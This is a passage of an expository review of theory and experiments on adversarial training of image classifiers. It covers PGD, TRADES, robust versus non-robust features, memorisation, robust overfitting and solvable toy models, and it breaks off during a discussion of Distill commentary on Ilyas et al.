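# Toy models of adversarial training: robust features, non-robust features and memorised examples

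## Adversarial training, kinds of feature and hard examples

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, to inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. A network that labels photographs accurately will often mislabel them after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Networks trained on adversarial examples mislabel such examples far less often, but they lose some accuracy on ordinary images, take much longer to train, and do far better on the images they trained on than on new ones.

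Large networks are too complicated for these effects to be derived exactly, so theorists have built toy models, which are classification problems simple enough to solve by hand, often with a linear classifier and Gaussian noise. These models divide the features a classifier can use into three kinds. Robust features still predict the label under attack, non-robust features predict it only when there is no attack, and the third kind only helps the classifier remember particular training examples. Theorists can then calculate how the share of difficult examples in the training data affects accuracy on typical and difficult inputs, with and without an attack. Experiments test whether the results also hold for real networks. Most use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

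### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where x is an input, y is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

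In the formula, the attacker picks the alteration δ, from an allowed set S, that raises the loss the most for each example. The trainer then adjusts θ to lower the loss at those worst points. In most work S is a box, meaning that the attacker may move every pixel value up or down by at most ε, the perturbation budget. A common budget for CIFAR images is 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole alteration. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no alteration within the budget can fool the model. That guarantee covers nothing outside S, and it depends on finding the true maximum, which is infeasible for a deep network of substantial size.

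Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual approximation. It starts from a random point in the box and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any value outside the box to its nearest edge. Suppose a pixel has an original level of 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If earlier steps have brought the pixel to 107 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 105, which the projection leaves unchanged. After about ten such steps, the trainer updates the network's weights on the altered image,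 as in ordinary training. The method is slow because each weight update requires those ten extra gradient computations. To see whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random positions around single images. The final losses were close together, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), splits the error under attack into two parts. One part comes from inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack, and the other from inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The TRADES loss therefore has one term for accuracy on the unaltered input and another for the largest difference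 that an attacker can cause between the model's predictions on the unaltered and altered inputs. A weight β, often 6, balances the two terms.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. Because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed, every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to two faults in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero when the model is very confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks and counts the model as beaten on an image if any of them works. Under AutoAttack,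 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed AutoAttack results for each, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For plain adversarial training, robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is probably a few points too high, which matters more when comparing results between studies than within one.

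### Robust and non-robust features

The definitions that most toy models build on come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

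It is robust if the agreement survives the worst allowed alteration of every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed alterations. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose the budget is ε = 0.5 and the input has two coordinates, each with variance one. The first is 0.9y plus Gaussian noise and the second is 0.2y plus Gaussian noise. Their correlations with the label y are 0.9 and 0.2, so both are useful features. An attacker can push each coordinate by 0.5 against the label, which changes the coefficient of y to 0.4 in the first and −0.3 in the second. The first feature is therefore robust, but the second now points to the wrong class on average.

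Many signals this weak can together predict the label accurately. If a hundred coordinates like the second have independent noise, the sign of their average gives the right label about 98% of the time, which is as good as the first coordinate alone. Nothing in ordinary training therefore favours one over the other. Under attack, however, the first coordinate is still right about 82% of the time, while the average is almost never right.

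Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 0.1, the second coordinate would keep a correlation of 0.1 and count as robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definitions don't fit intuition perfectly, because a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one can qualify as useful and non-robust. They argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation of what real networks do.

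### Memorisation and the long tail

Both correlations are averages over all the inputs that might occur. They leave no room for a property that marks out one training image and means nothing anywhere else, yet a network can use such a property to fit that image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measured how far a training algorithm A does this with example i of a training set S:

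$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model h labels the example correctly after training on the full set, and the second is the chance after training on the set without it. These are probabilities because training is partly random, for instance in the starting weights. If networks label an odd-looking bird correctly in 98% of the runs that include it and 10% of those that leave it out, its score is 0.88. An ordinary bird might score 0.01. The average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, so the gap is a rough gauge of memorisation. In one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-100, the gap on unaltered images was about 42 points.

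Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead estimates it from 4,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% subset of CIFAR-100. For each image, the paper compares the networks trained on that image with the rest, so every network contributes to the estimate for every image.

Feldman argued that, on realistic data, a model has to memorise some training examples to generalise well. Suppose each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species in different poses, and that a few subpopulations are common while many are rare. A training set of N images will then contain exactly one example of many subpopulations. That example may represent a group that makes up about 1/N of the data, in which case memorising its label lets the model classify the rest of the group correctly.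 Or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur. A learner can't tell which from a single example, so to benefit from memorising the first kind it must also memorise the second, along with some mislabelled images.

Feldman's theorem concerns lone examples, each the only sample from its subpopulation. Each one that a learner fails to fit raises its expected error above the best achievable by at least the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then lone examples. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% with ten classes.

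The argument assumes that a learner cannot do well on a subpopulation before it has seen a member. Where common features carry over to rare groups, less accuracy is lost by not memorising rare examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far theoretical settings of this kind generalise to more typical datasets. The measured effect is modest. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 and lost 3.4 points of test accuracy, compared with 2.6 points when they removed a random set of the same size. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.92% of the test set, whose correct classification depended heavily on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of these, it depended on a single training image.

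The long-tail argument does not address adversarial attacks. Memorising one unusual bird image may help a network label the next one correctly without making that label robust to attack.

### Three measures of difficulty

Researchers who study adversarial training agree that some training examples are harder than others, but they identify them in different ways. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) count errors during training in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their toy model assumes that hard examples have no robust features. In one experiment, they count how often the model misclassifies each image over the first 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and treat the 5,000 images with the most errors as hard. They choose the size of this set themselves, and in other experiments they use 10,000.

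Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, use Feldman's score to classify training images. They call an image atypical if its score is above 0.15 (about 40% of CIFAR-100) and typical if it is below 0.02. The scores come from standard training, although the study is about adversarial training.

Lee and Chung (2026) run the strictest test in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, a separate paper from that of Lee, Lee and colleagues. For each network design, they train 60 networks, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and stop each network at its peak robust accuracy. They call an image unlearnable if all 60 misclassify it. The number of unlearnable images falls from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 5,217 for the mid-sized ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10, so many of the images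 that smaller networks cannot learn are evidently not just bad images.

The three sets need not coincide, and in some cases they should not. Feldman's score compares how often models classify an image correctly when trained with and without it, so an image that training never manages to fit scores close to zero. The same image would rank highest by accumulated error and could well be unlearnable. Standard training rarely produces such cases, since it fits nearly everything, but robust training stopped at its peak leaves thousands. An ordinary image may also lie so close to the decision boundary that a small alteration carries it across. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, point out that some data naturally lie there. Such an image can have a low memorisation score under standard training and still be very hard to classify correctly under attack.

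Any claim about the hard share, the fraction n/(m+n) of a training set with n hard and m typical examples, depends on this choice of measure. On CIFAR-10, the unlearnable images make up 3% of the training set for the largest of these networks and 18% for the smallest.

### Robust overfitting

Under standard training, a network that keeps fitting its training data usually does no worse on new data, and often does a little better. Under adversarial training, however, robust test accuracy peaks partway through and then falls, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave the first full description of this effect, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. The error on attacked test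 images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

Rice and colleagues tried gentler learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation. When models were trained to the end, none of these methods did better than stopping when robust accuracy peaked. Early stopping also let plain PGD training match TRADES, whose published error against the same attack was 43.4%. Much of the apparent algorithmic progress was therefore due to when people stopped training.

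## How adversarial training drops non-robust features in solvable models

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even when it is stopped at the right moment. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Standard accuracy fell from 92.20% to 79.57%, while robust accuracy rose from zero to 41.93%. Training on an equal mix of altered and unaltered images instead gave higher standard accuracy (84.72%) but lower robust accuracy (37.56%).

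With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The loss of accuracy appeared as the training set grew, so a shortage of data does not explain it. Tsipras and colleagues therefore looked for a problem in which robustness reduces accuracy even with unlimited data, and found a very simple one.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

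The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input has d + 1 coordinates:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The weak coordinates are independent given the label, and their mean η is small, of order 1/√d. For example, with p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first coordinate alone gives the right label 95% of the time, while any single weak coordinate does so only 51.2% of the time.

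The average of all 10,000 is far more reliable, as it was for the hundred weak coordinates in the earlier example. It has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time. A classifier optimized only for standard accuracy should rely on the average and give x₁ little weight.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak coordinate. This moves each mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, giving the coordinates the distribution they have in the opposite class. Their average is then right about 0.1% of the time. Averaging cancels noise that pushes different coordinates in different directions, but it doesn't cancel the attack, which pushes them all the same way. The first coordinate moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so it keeps its sign.

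### The trade-off theorem

A cleverer classifier might try to combine the two sources and get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier of any kind has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof needs two error rates, each averaged over the two classes. Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs where x₁ has the right sign, and B its error rate on those where x₁ has the wrong sign. The weak coordinates come from the true class in both cases. The standard error is then

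$$pA + (1-p)B \;\le\; \delta$$

Suppose the attacker shifts every weak coordinate by 2η against the label. In a share p of cases, x₁ is right and the weak coordinates now look like those of the other class. Such an input is indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier errs on those unaltered inputs with probability B, so it labels the altered input correctly with probability B. In the remaining cases, every coordinate points to the wrong class, and the classifier gives the true label with probability A. Robust accuracy is therefore at most pB + (1−p)A. Multiplying the standard error by p/(1−p) gives pB + p²A/(1−p), which is at least as large as pB + (1−p)A because p is at least one half. Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1−p) times the standard error.

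With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the cap on robust accuracy is 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%. The first coordinate, x₁, is misleading on 5% of inputs, and a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can get at most a fifth of those wrong. So when x₁ conflicts with the weak coordinates, the classifier's output matches x₁ at most 20% of the time. An attack creates the same conflict in the 95% of inputs where x₁ is correct, and the classifier is right on at most 20% of these, or 19% of all inputs. At 96% standard accuracy the cap rises to 76%, and at 95% it reaches 95%, which a classifier that uses x₁ alone attains.

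More data cannot help, since the theorem covers every classifier, including the best possible one. The theorem does require p to be below 1, meaning that no feature is both robust and almost always right. This assumption is the weakest point in applying the theorem to photographs, because people seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks exploit brittle features that people ignore. They add that a network may depend on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the 13-point loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable.

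### When a weight goes to zero

The theorem limits what any classifier can achieve, without settling which classifier adversarial training finds. For a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w·x, a short calculation gives the answer. The attacker's best move is to shift each coordinate by ε against the label, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The margin, meaning the score in favour of the true label, becomes

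$$y\,w^\top x \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A coordinate with mean μy, where μ > 0, contributes |w|(μ − ε) to this margin on average if its weight w is positive, and −|w|(μ + ε) if w is negative. When μ < ε, both contributions are negative, so any nonzero weight lowers the average margin.

A lower average margin does not by itself mean a higher loss. Tsipras and colleagues use a soft-margin support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a small penalty on the squared weights. The hinge loss is convex, so random variation in one coordinate's contribution to the margin cannot lower the average loss below its value at the average contribution. If μ < ε, any nonzero weight makes that average contribution negative. Setting the weight to zero therefore never raises the loss and strictly reduces the penalty, so the best weight is exactly zero.

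In the example, each of the 10,000 weak coordinates contributes −0.03|w| on average, and adversarial training discards them all but keeps the first coordinate, whose mean is 0.9y. The resulting classifier is 95% accurate with or without the attack. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, standard training of the same kind of classifier gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy.

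The weights on the weak coordinates vanish once ε exceeds η, which is half the budget that the trade-off theorem assumes. (The published proof gives the relevant mean as 2η − ε, apparently a slip, but the conclusion still holds when ε ≥ 2η.) Below η, the weak coordinates can still help. With ε = 0.01, their average keeps a mean of 0.02y under attack and gives the right label about 97.7% of the time, more often than x₁ does. The rule therefore removes features whose means are smaller than the budget, rather than favouring strong features as such.

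The sharp cut-off also comes from the shape of the attack. When the attack is confined to a box, the attacker can change every coordinate by the full ε at once, so even a tiny weight w adds a penalty of ε|w|. If the attack is limited in Euclidean length instead, the penalty is ε times the length of the whole weight vector. Adding a small weight w to an existing classifier then raises the penalty in proportion to w², while the gain is proportional to w, so the gain is larger when w is small enough. Such an attack shrinks the weights on fragile features without driving them to zero.

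Tsipras and colleagues tested the rule on real images by training linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 5 and 7, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.2. Standard training put weight even on pixels with very little correlation with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε, and the sum of absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. Robust test accuracy rose from 14.95% to 74.65%. The threshold appeared even though pixels are far from independent, which clearly violates the model's assumptions. Standard training on a handful of the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier than adversarial training did. This is good evidence that, for linear classifiers at least, the benefit comes from the choice of features.

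### Alternating attack and refitting

The calculation so far assumes that the trainer minimises the worst-case loss directly. In practice, the trainer attacks the current model, fits it to the altered inputs, and repeats. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied whether this alternation reaches the same solution as direct minimisation. They modelled it as a game where attacker and trainer each make the best reply to the other's last move. The classifier is linear, with the same hinge loss and penalty. Features may have any distribution, as long as they are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes.

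A single weak feature with mean 0.01y and a budget of 0.02 shows why training can fail to settle. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker subtracts 0.02y and the mean becomes −0.01y. The trainer fits these altered inputs and makes the weight negative. The attacker's best attack is now to add 0.02y, so the mean becomes 0.03y and the trainer makes the weight positive again. The weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. The squared change in the weight vector is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on non-robust features, so training can settle only if those weights shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weights do not shrink to zero when the weak features are numerous, the budget is more than twice each of their means, and the penalty on weights is large enough.

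The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player gains by changing only their own. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its mean, so the feature carries no information about the label. The trainer's best response is to give the feature zero weight, and the attacker then gains nothing from a bigger shift. All equilibria share the same classifier. The alternating attacker doesn't reach equilibrium because it shifts each feature by its full budget, which overshoots the mean and makes the feature informative again, with the sign reversed.

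In a simulation with 2,000 weak features and a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, alternating training produced 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Direct minimisation of the worst-case loss produced 70% on both. On the digits 0 and 1, with a perturbation budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% with alternating training and about 80% with direct minimisation.

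These digit experiments took five gradient steps on the weights for every new attack. With only one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the alternating method's robust accuracy fell by 10 points, and with three it fell by almost 20. One step works better because, at the attacker's best move, the gradient of the loss on the altered input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss (Danskin's theorem). A single step per attack is therefore a step down the worst-case loss itself, while further steps fit an attack that the attacker would no longer choose. The usual procedure of Mądry and colleagues takes one step per attack, so the result of Balcan and colleagues applies less to ordinary adversarial training than to training that fits each attack too thoroughly.

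*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) supports this reading. It proves that, for logistic regression under a box attack, gradient descent turns towards the robust max-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin under attack is as large as possible for the length of its weight vector. An earlier proof of the same tendency required steps that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension. However, the weights may not get closer to the best solution at every step. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) covers regression with a squared loss under Euclidean attacks, with a fresh example at every step. In this setting no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress, whereas standard training on noiseless data does have such a rate.

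### Small samples and attacks on the signal

The largest worst-case margin on the training set is useful only if it carries over to new inputs. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) constructed a case where it does not, and adversarial training makes a classifier less robust than standard training would.

In the model of Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate is exactly yr/2, so its sign always gives the label. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise, and there are fewer training examples than noise coordinates. The attacker may move only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so no attack flips its sign. Clarysse and colleagues call an attack that uses its whole budget on the signal a directed attack.

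With so few examples, some direction in the noise separates the two classes of training examples perfectly, by a margin γ. It works like a memorisation feature, since it fits these particular examples and predicts nothing about new ones. The max-margin classifier mixes it with the signal. Give the signal a weight a and the noise direction a weight b, with a² + b² = 1. The worst-case training margin is

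$$a\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\right) + b\,\gamma$$

and it is largest when a and b stand in the ratio (r/2 − ε_train) to γ. Training against a stronger attack makes the signal look weaker, so the classifier moves weight from the signal to the noise. For noise of variance one, its error on new inputs under an attack of size ε_test is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\right)\left(\tfrac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\right)}{\gamma}\right)$$

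where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error rises with every increase in ε_train. With r = 12, 1,000 coordinates and 50 examples, γ is about 4.5. Against a test attack of 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of roughly 2% after standard training and roughly 30% after training on that same attack. The gap widens as the examples become scarcer, until standard training also fails to find the signal.

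Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks. They pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds, and let the attacker darken, brighten or blur the bird but not the background. With 20 training images, robust error rose as the attack budget used in training grew. Adversarial training made predictions slightly less likely to change under attack, but the rise in standard error outweighed this. With 50 images, training against motion blur helped. Early stopping did not fix the problem in small samples.

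The harm is specific to directed attacks. When Clarysse and colleagues switched to ordinary box and Euclidean limits, adversarial training improved robustness even with few images. The result therefore does not overturn the zero-weight rule for the attacks most studies use, but it does show that weight taken from an attacked feature must shift to other features, which in small samples can be ones that only fit the training set.

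### An exact solution for large data sets and many features

Most data sets fall between these extremes, with many examples and a comparable number of features. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) solved this case exactly for linear classifiers in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. In their model, inputs are Gaussian, and labels come from a fixed linear rule, the teacher, with some noise. The number of examples n and the dimension d both grow without limit at a fixed ratio α = n/d. The attacker can perturb each input within an ellipsoid, so the largest allowed perturbation can vary by direction.

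In this limit, random fluctuations average out, and the trained classifier's errors converge to fixed values that depend on a few summary quantities, such as its alignment with the teacher and the amount by which an attacker can move its score. Eight coupled equations determine these quantities, and simulations with d = 1,000 already agreed well with the solution. Robust error is the sum of the standard error and a boundary error, the same two parts that TRADES separates. Better alignment with the teacher lowers the standard error but, for a fixed attack, raises the boundary error, because directions that predict the label are often directions in which the attack works.

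Features come in blocks, each with its own variance ψ and its own training budget, written here as Δ. When data are plentiful, the equations imply that adversarial training multiplies the weights in a block by a factor proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\hat V + \hat P\,\Delta/\psi}$$

where V̂ and P̂ are two of the eight quantities and P̂ is zero under standard training. Features with a small variance relative to the attack shrink the most. This is a gradual version of the zero-weight rule, as one would expect from an attack without the corners of a box.

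If there is only one type of feature, every weight shrinks by the same factor. Rescaling a linear classifier changes none of its decisions, so adversarial training should achieve nothing. Tanner and colleagues proved that with one block, the difference between adversarial and standard training, in both standard and robust error, disappears at least as fast as 1/α. When α is large, adversarial training helps only if features differ in robustness and it can shift weight towards the more robust ones.

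In a model with one block of robust features and one of non-robust features, defending the non-robust features more heavily lowered the boundary error but raised the standard error, so the total robust error could rise or fall. Tanner and colleagues derived a condition under which it falls, which always holds when the test attack is weak enough. Spreading the defence evenly worked well, because an even defence already affects the non-robust features most.

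If the attack acts mainly on directions unrelated to the label, a large enough training budget removes the boundary error without harming standard accuracy. If it acts on directions the teacher uses, there is a single best training budget, and going beyond it increases robust error. The weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are both useful and fragile, so protecting against attacks on them lowers standard accuracy.

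### What a two-layer network learns, and in what order

The order in which a network learns features can determine which solution it reaches, whereas a linear model has a single best solution, so the order hardly matters. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network trained on artificial images, each made of P patches with Gaussian noise. Each class has a robust feature vector u and a non-robust one v, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. A few patches contain u at a high strength α, like a cat's ears in a photograph. The many remaining patches contain v at a low strength β, like a faint texture across the whole picture.

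The theorems rest on two conditions. Each robust patch is much stronger than any non-robust patch, yet the sum of β³ (or a higher power) over the non-robust patches is much larger than the same sum of α over the robust ones. The cube matches the network's activation function, which is proportional to z³ for small positive inputs z. If a filter has learned u to a degree A and v to a degree B, then early in standard training the two grow as

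$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2\!\!\sum_{\text{robust}}\!\alpha^3, \qquad\quad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2\!\!\sum_{\text{non-robust}}\!\beta^3$$

for a small constant c. In Li and Li's simulation each input has one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so B grows faster despite the weakness of each patch. Because growth depends on the square of what the network has already learned, a modest lead soon becomes a large one. Once v alone is enough to fit the labels, the loss is nearly flat and A stops growing while still small.

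Standard training produces a network with almost perfect standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. An attacker can defeat it by erasing v from the non-robust patches and adding the v of another class. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

Adversarial training also starts with the network learning v. Li and Li's attack takes one gradient step on the input and clips the result to the budget. While the weights are small, the gradient is too, so the attack barely changes the image. As B grows, the attack gets stronger, until it can cancel the non-robust patches and B stops growing. It cannot cancel the robust patches, so A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, the budget is 1.2, so the attack can cancel a non-robust patch of strength 1 but leaves 0.8 of a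 robust patch of strength 2. The network had perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy until around epoch 150 of 1,000.

"Dropping" non-robust features thus means something weaker here than in the linear model. The network partly learns non-robust features first, and robust features later outgrow them, but the network does not set the non-robust features' weights to zero.

The model also differs from that of Tsipras and colleagues in that a network can become robust while losing little accuracy. Every image contains its robust feature, so a network that has learned only robust features classifies unaltered images almost perfectly. Both a robust and a non-robust solution fit the data, and the training method determines which one the network reaches. Li and Li can therefore explain why standard training produces a fragile network when a robust one was available, but not why adversarial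 training loses accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their proof covers two-layer networks and a one-step attack, and they leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

The researchers also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Using a method from Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt the images in two versions. The first kept only what a standard network represents internally, and the second kept only what an adversarially trained network represents. They then tracked how well new networks classified each version during training. Standard training mainly improved accuracy on the first version, while adversarial training limited accuracy on the first and raised it on the second. These results agree with the theory, which is encouraging, but the agreement is partly built into the method because adversarially trained networks defined which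 features counted as robust.

A network's limited number of dimensions may give it another reason to drop non-robust features. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop non-robust features, and that their remaining features overlap less as a result. Its proposed explanation is that every feature an attacker flips adds to the loss, and that non-robust features interfere more with other stored features. The first claim is close to the linear argument. The second has no counterpart there and is so far an unproven hypothesis, though it fits the measured overlaps.

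## Evidence that real networks use robust and non-robust features

In a solvable model, the theorist decides which features are robust, but nobody can list the features of a photograph. Evidence about real networks therefore has to come from changing the training images and checking what a network still learns from them. Ilyas and colleagues ran the best-known such experiments in 2019, on CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet. They limited the Euclidean length of adversarial perturbations, to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

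### Rebuilding the training images

Ilyas and colleagues first tested whether ordinary training produces a robust network when the images contain only robust features. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, and took the activations in its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations were close to those of x. They gave the result the label of x. Because the starting image was chosen independently of that label, features that the robust network does not use should be almost useless for predicting the labels in the new "robust" set. They built a "non-robust" set the same way, but matched the activations of a network with standard training.

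They then trained new networks on these sets without any attack and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, "robust" set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, "non-robust" set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

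Standard training on the "robust" set gave a moderately robust network, so standard training does not produce a fragile network on every dataset. Other network designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt images did not merely encode the first network's weights. But most of the robustness at the larger budget was lost. Ilyas and colleagues attributed this partly to poor generalisation from the rebuilt images and partly to the difference between rebuilt and ordinary test images.

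### Relabelling attacked images

The second experiment removed nearly all the information a person could use. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class, ran 100 steps of PGD to make a standard network assign the image to that class, and gave the altered image the target's label. They chose targets at random in one version and always took the next class on the list in the other, so that every airplane was labelled "car" and every car "bird". The alterations are almost invisible, so the second set looks entirely mislabelled to a person.

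New networks trained on these images did surprisingly well on ordinary test images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, they reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones. On the nine-class ImageNet, they reached 87.9% and 64.4%. If adversarial perturbations were only quirks of one network, or accidents of a finite training set, a new network could not have learned anything from them that helped it classify ordinary images.

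The result with fixed targets is stronger evidence. In that training set, the visible shape of an airplane also predicts the label "car", so a network that relied on shape would call ordinary airplanes cars and score close to zero. The networks reached 43.7% accuracy, which means they learned a great deal from the perturbations even though they could have relied on shape.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-target set to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. They trained five network designs on it. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if these designs pick up similar non-robust features.

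### Leaks, mixtures and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the random-target set might still contain robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. Assigning random labels makes the feature uncorrelated with the label, but the attack then pushes it towards the new label, so a cat labelled "cat" has 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" has 0.9. If the labels are also coded as +1 for cat and −1 for dog, the product of feature and label now averages 0.1 instead of 0, and a network can learn from that correlation.

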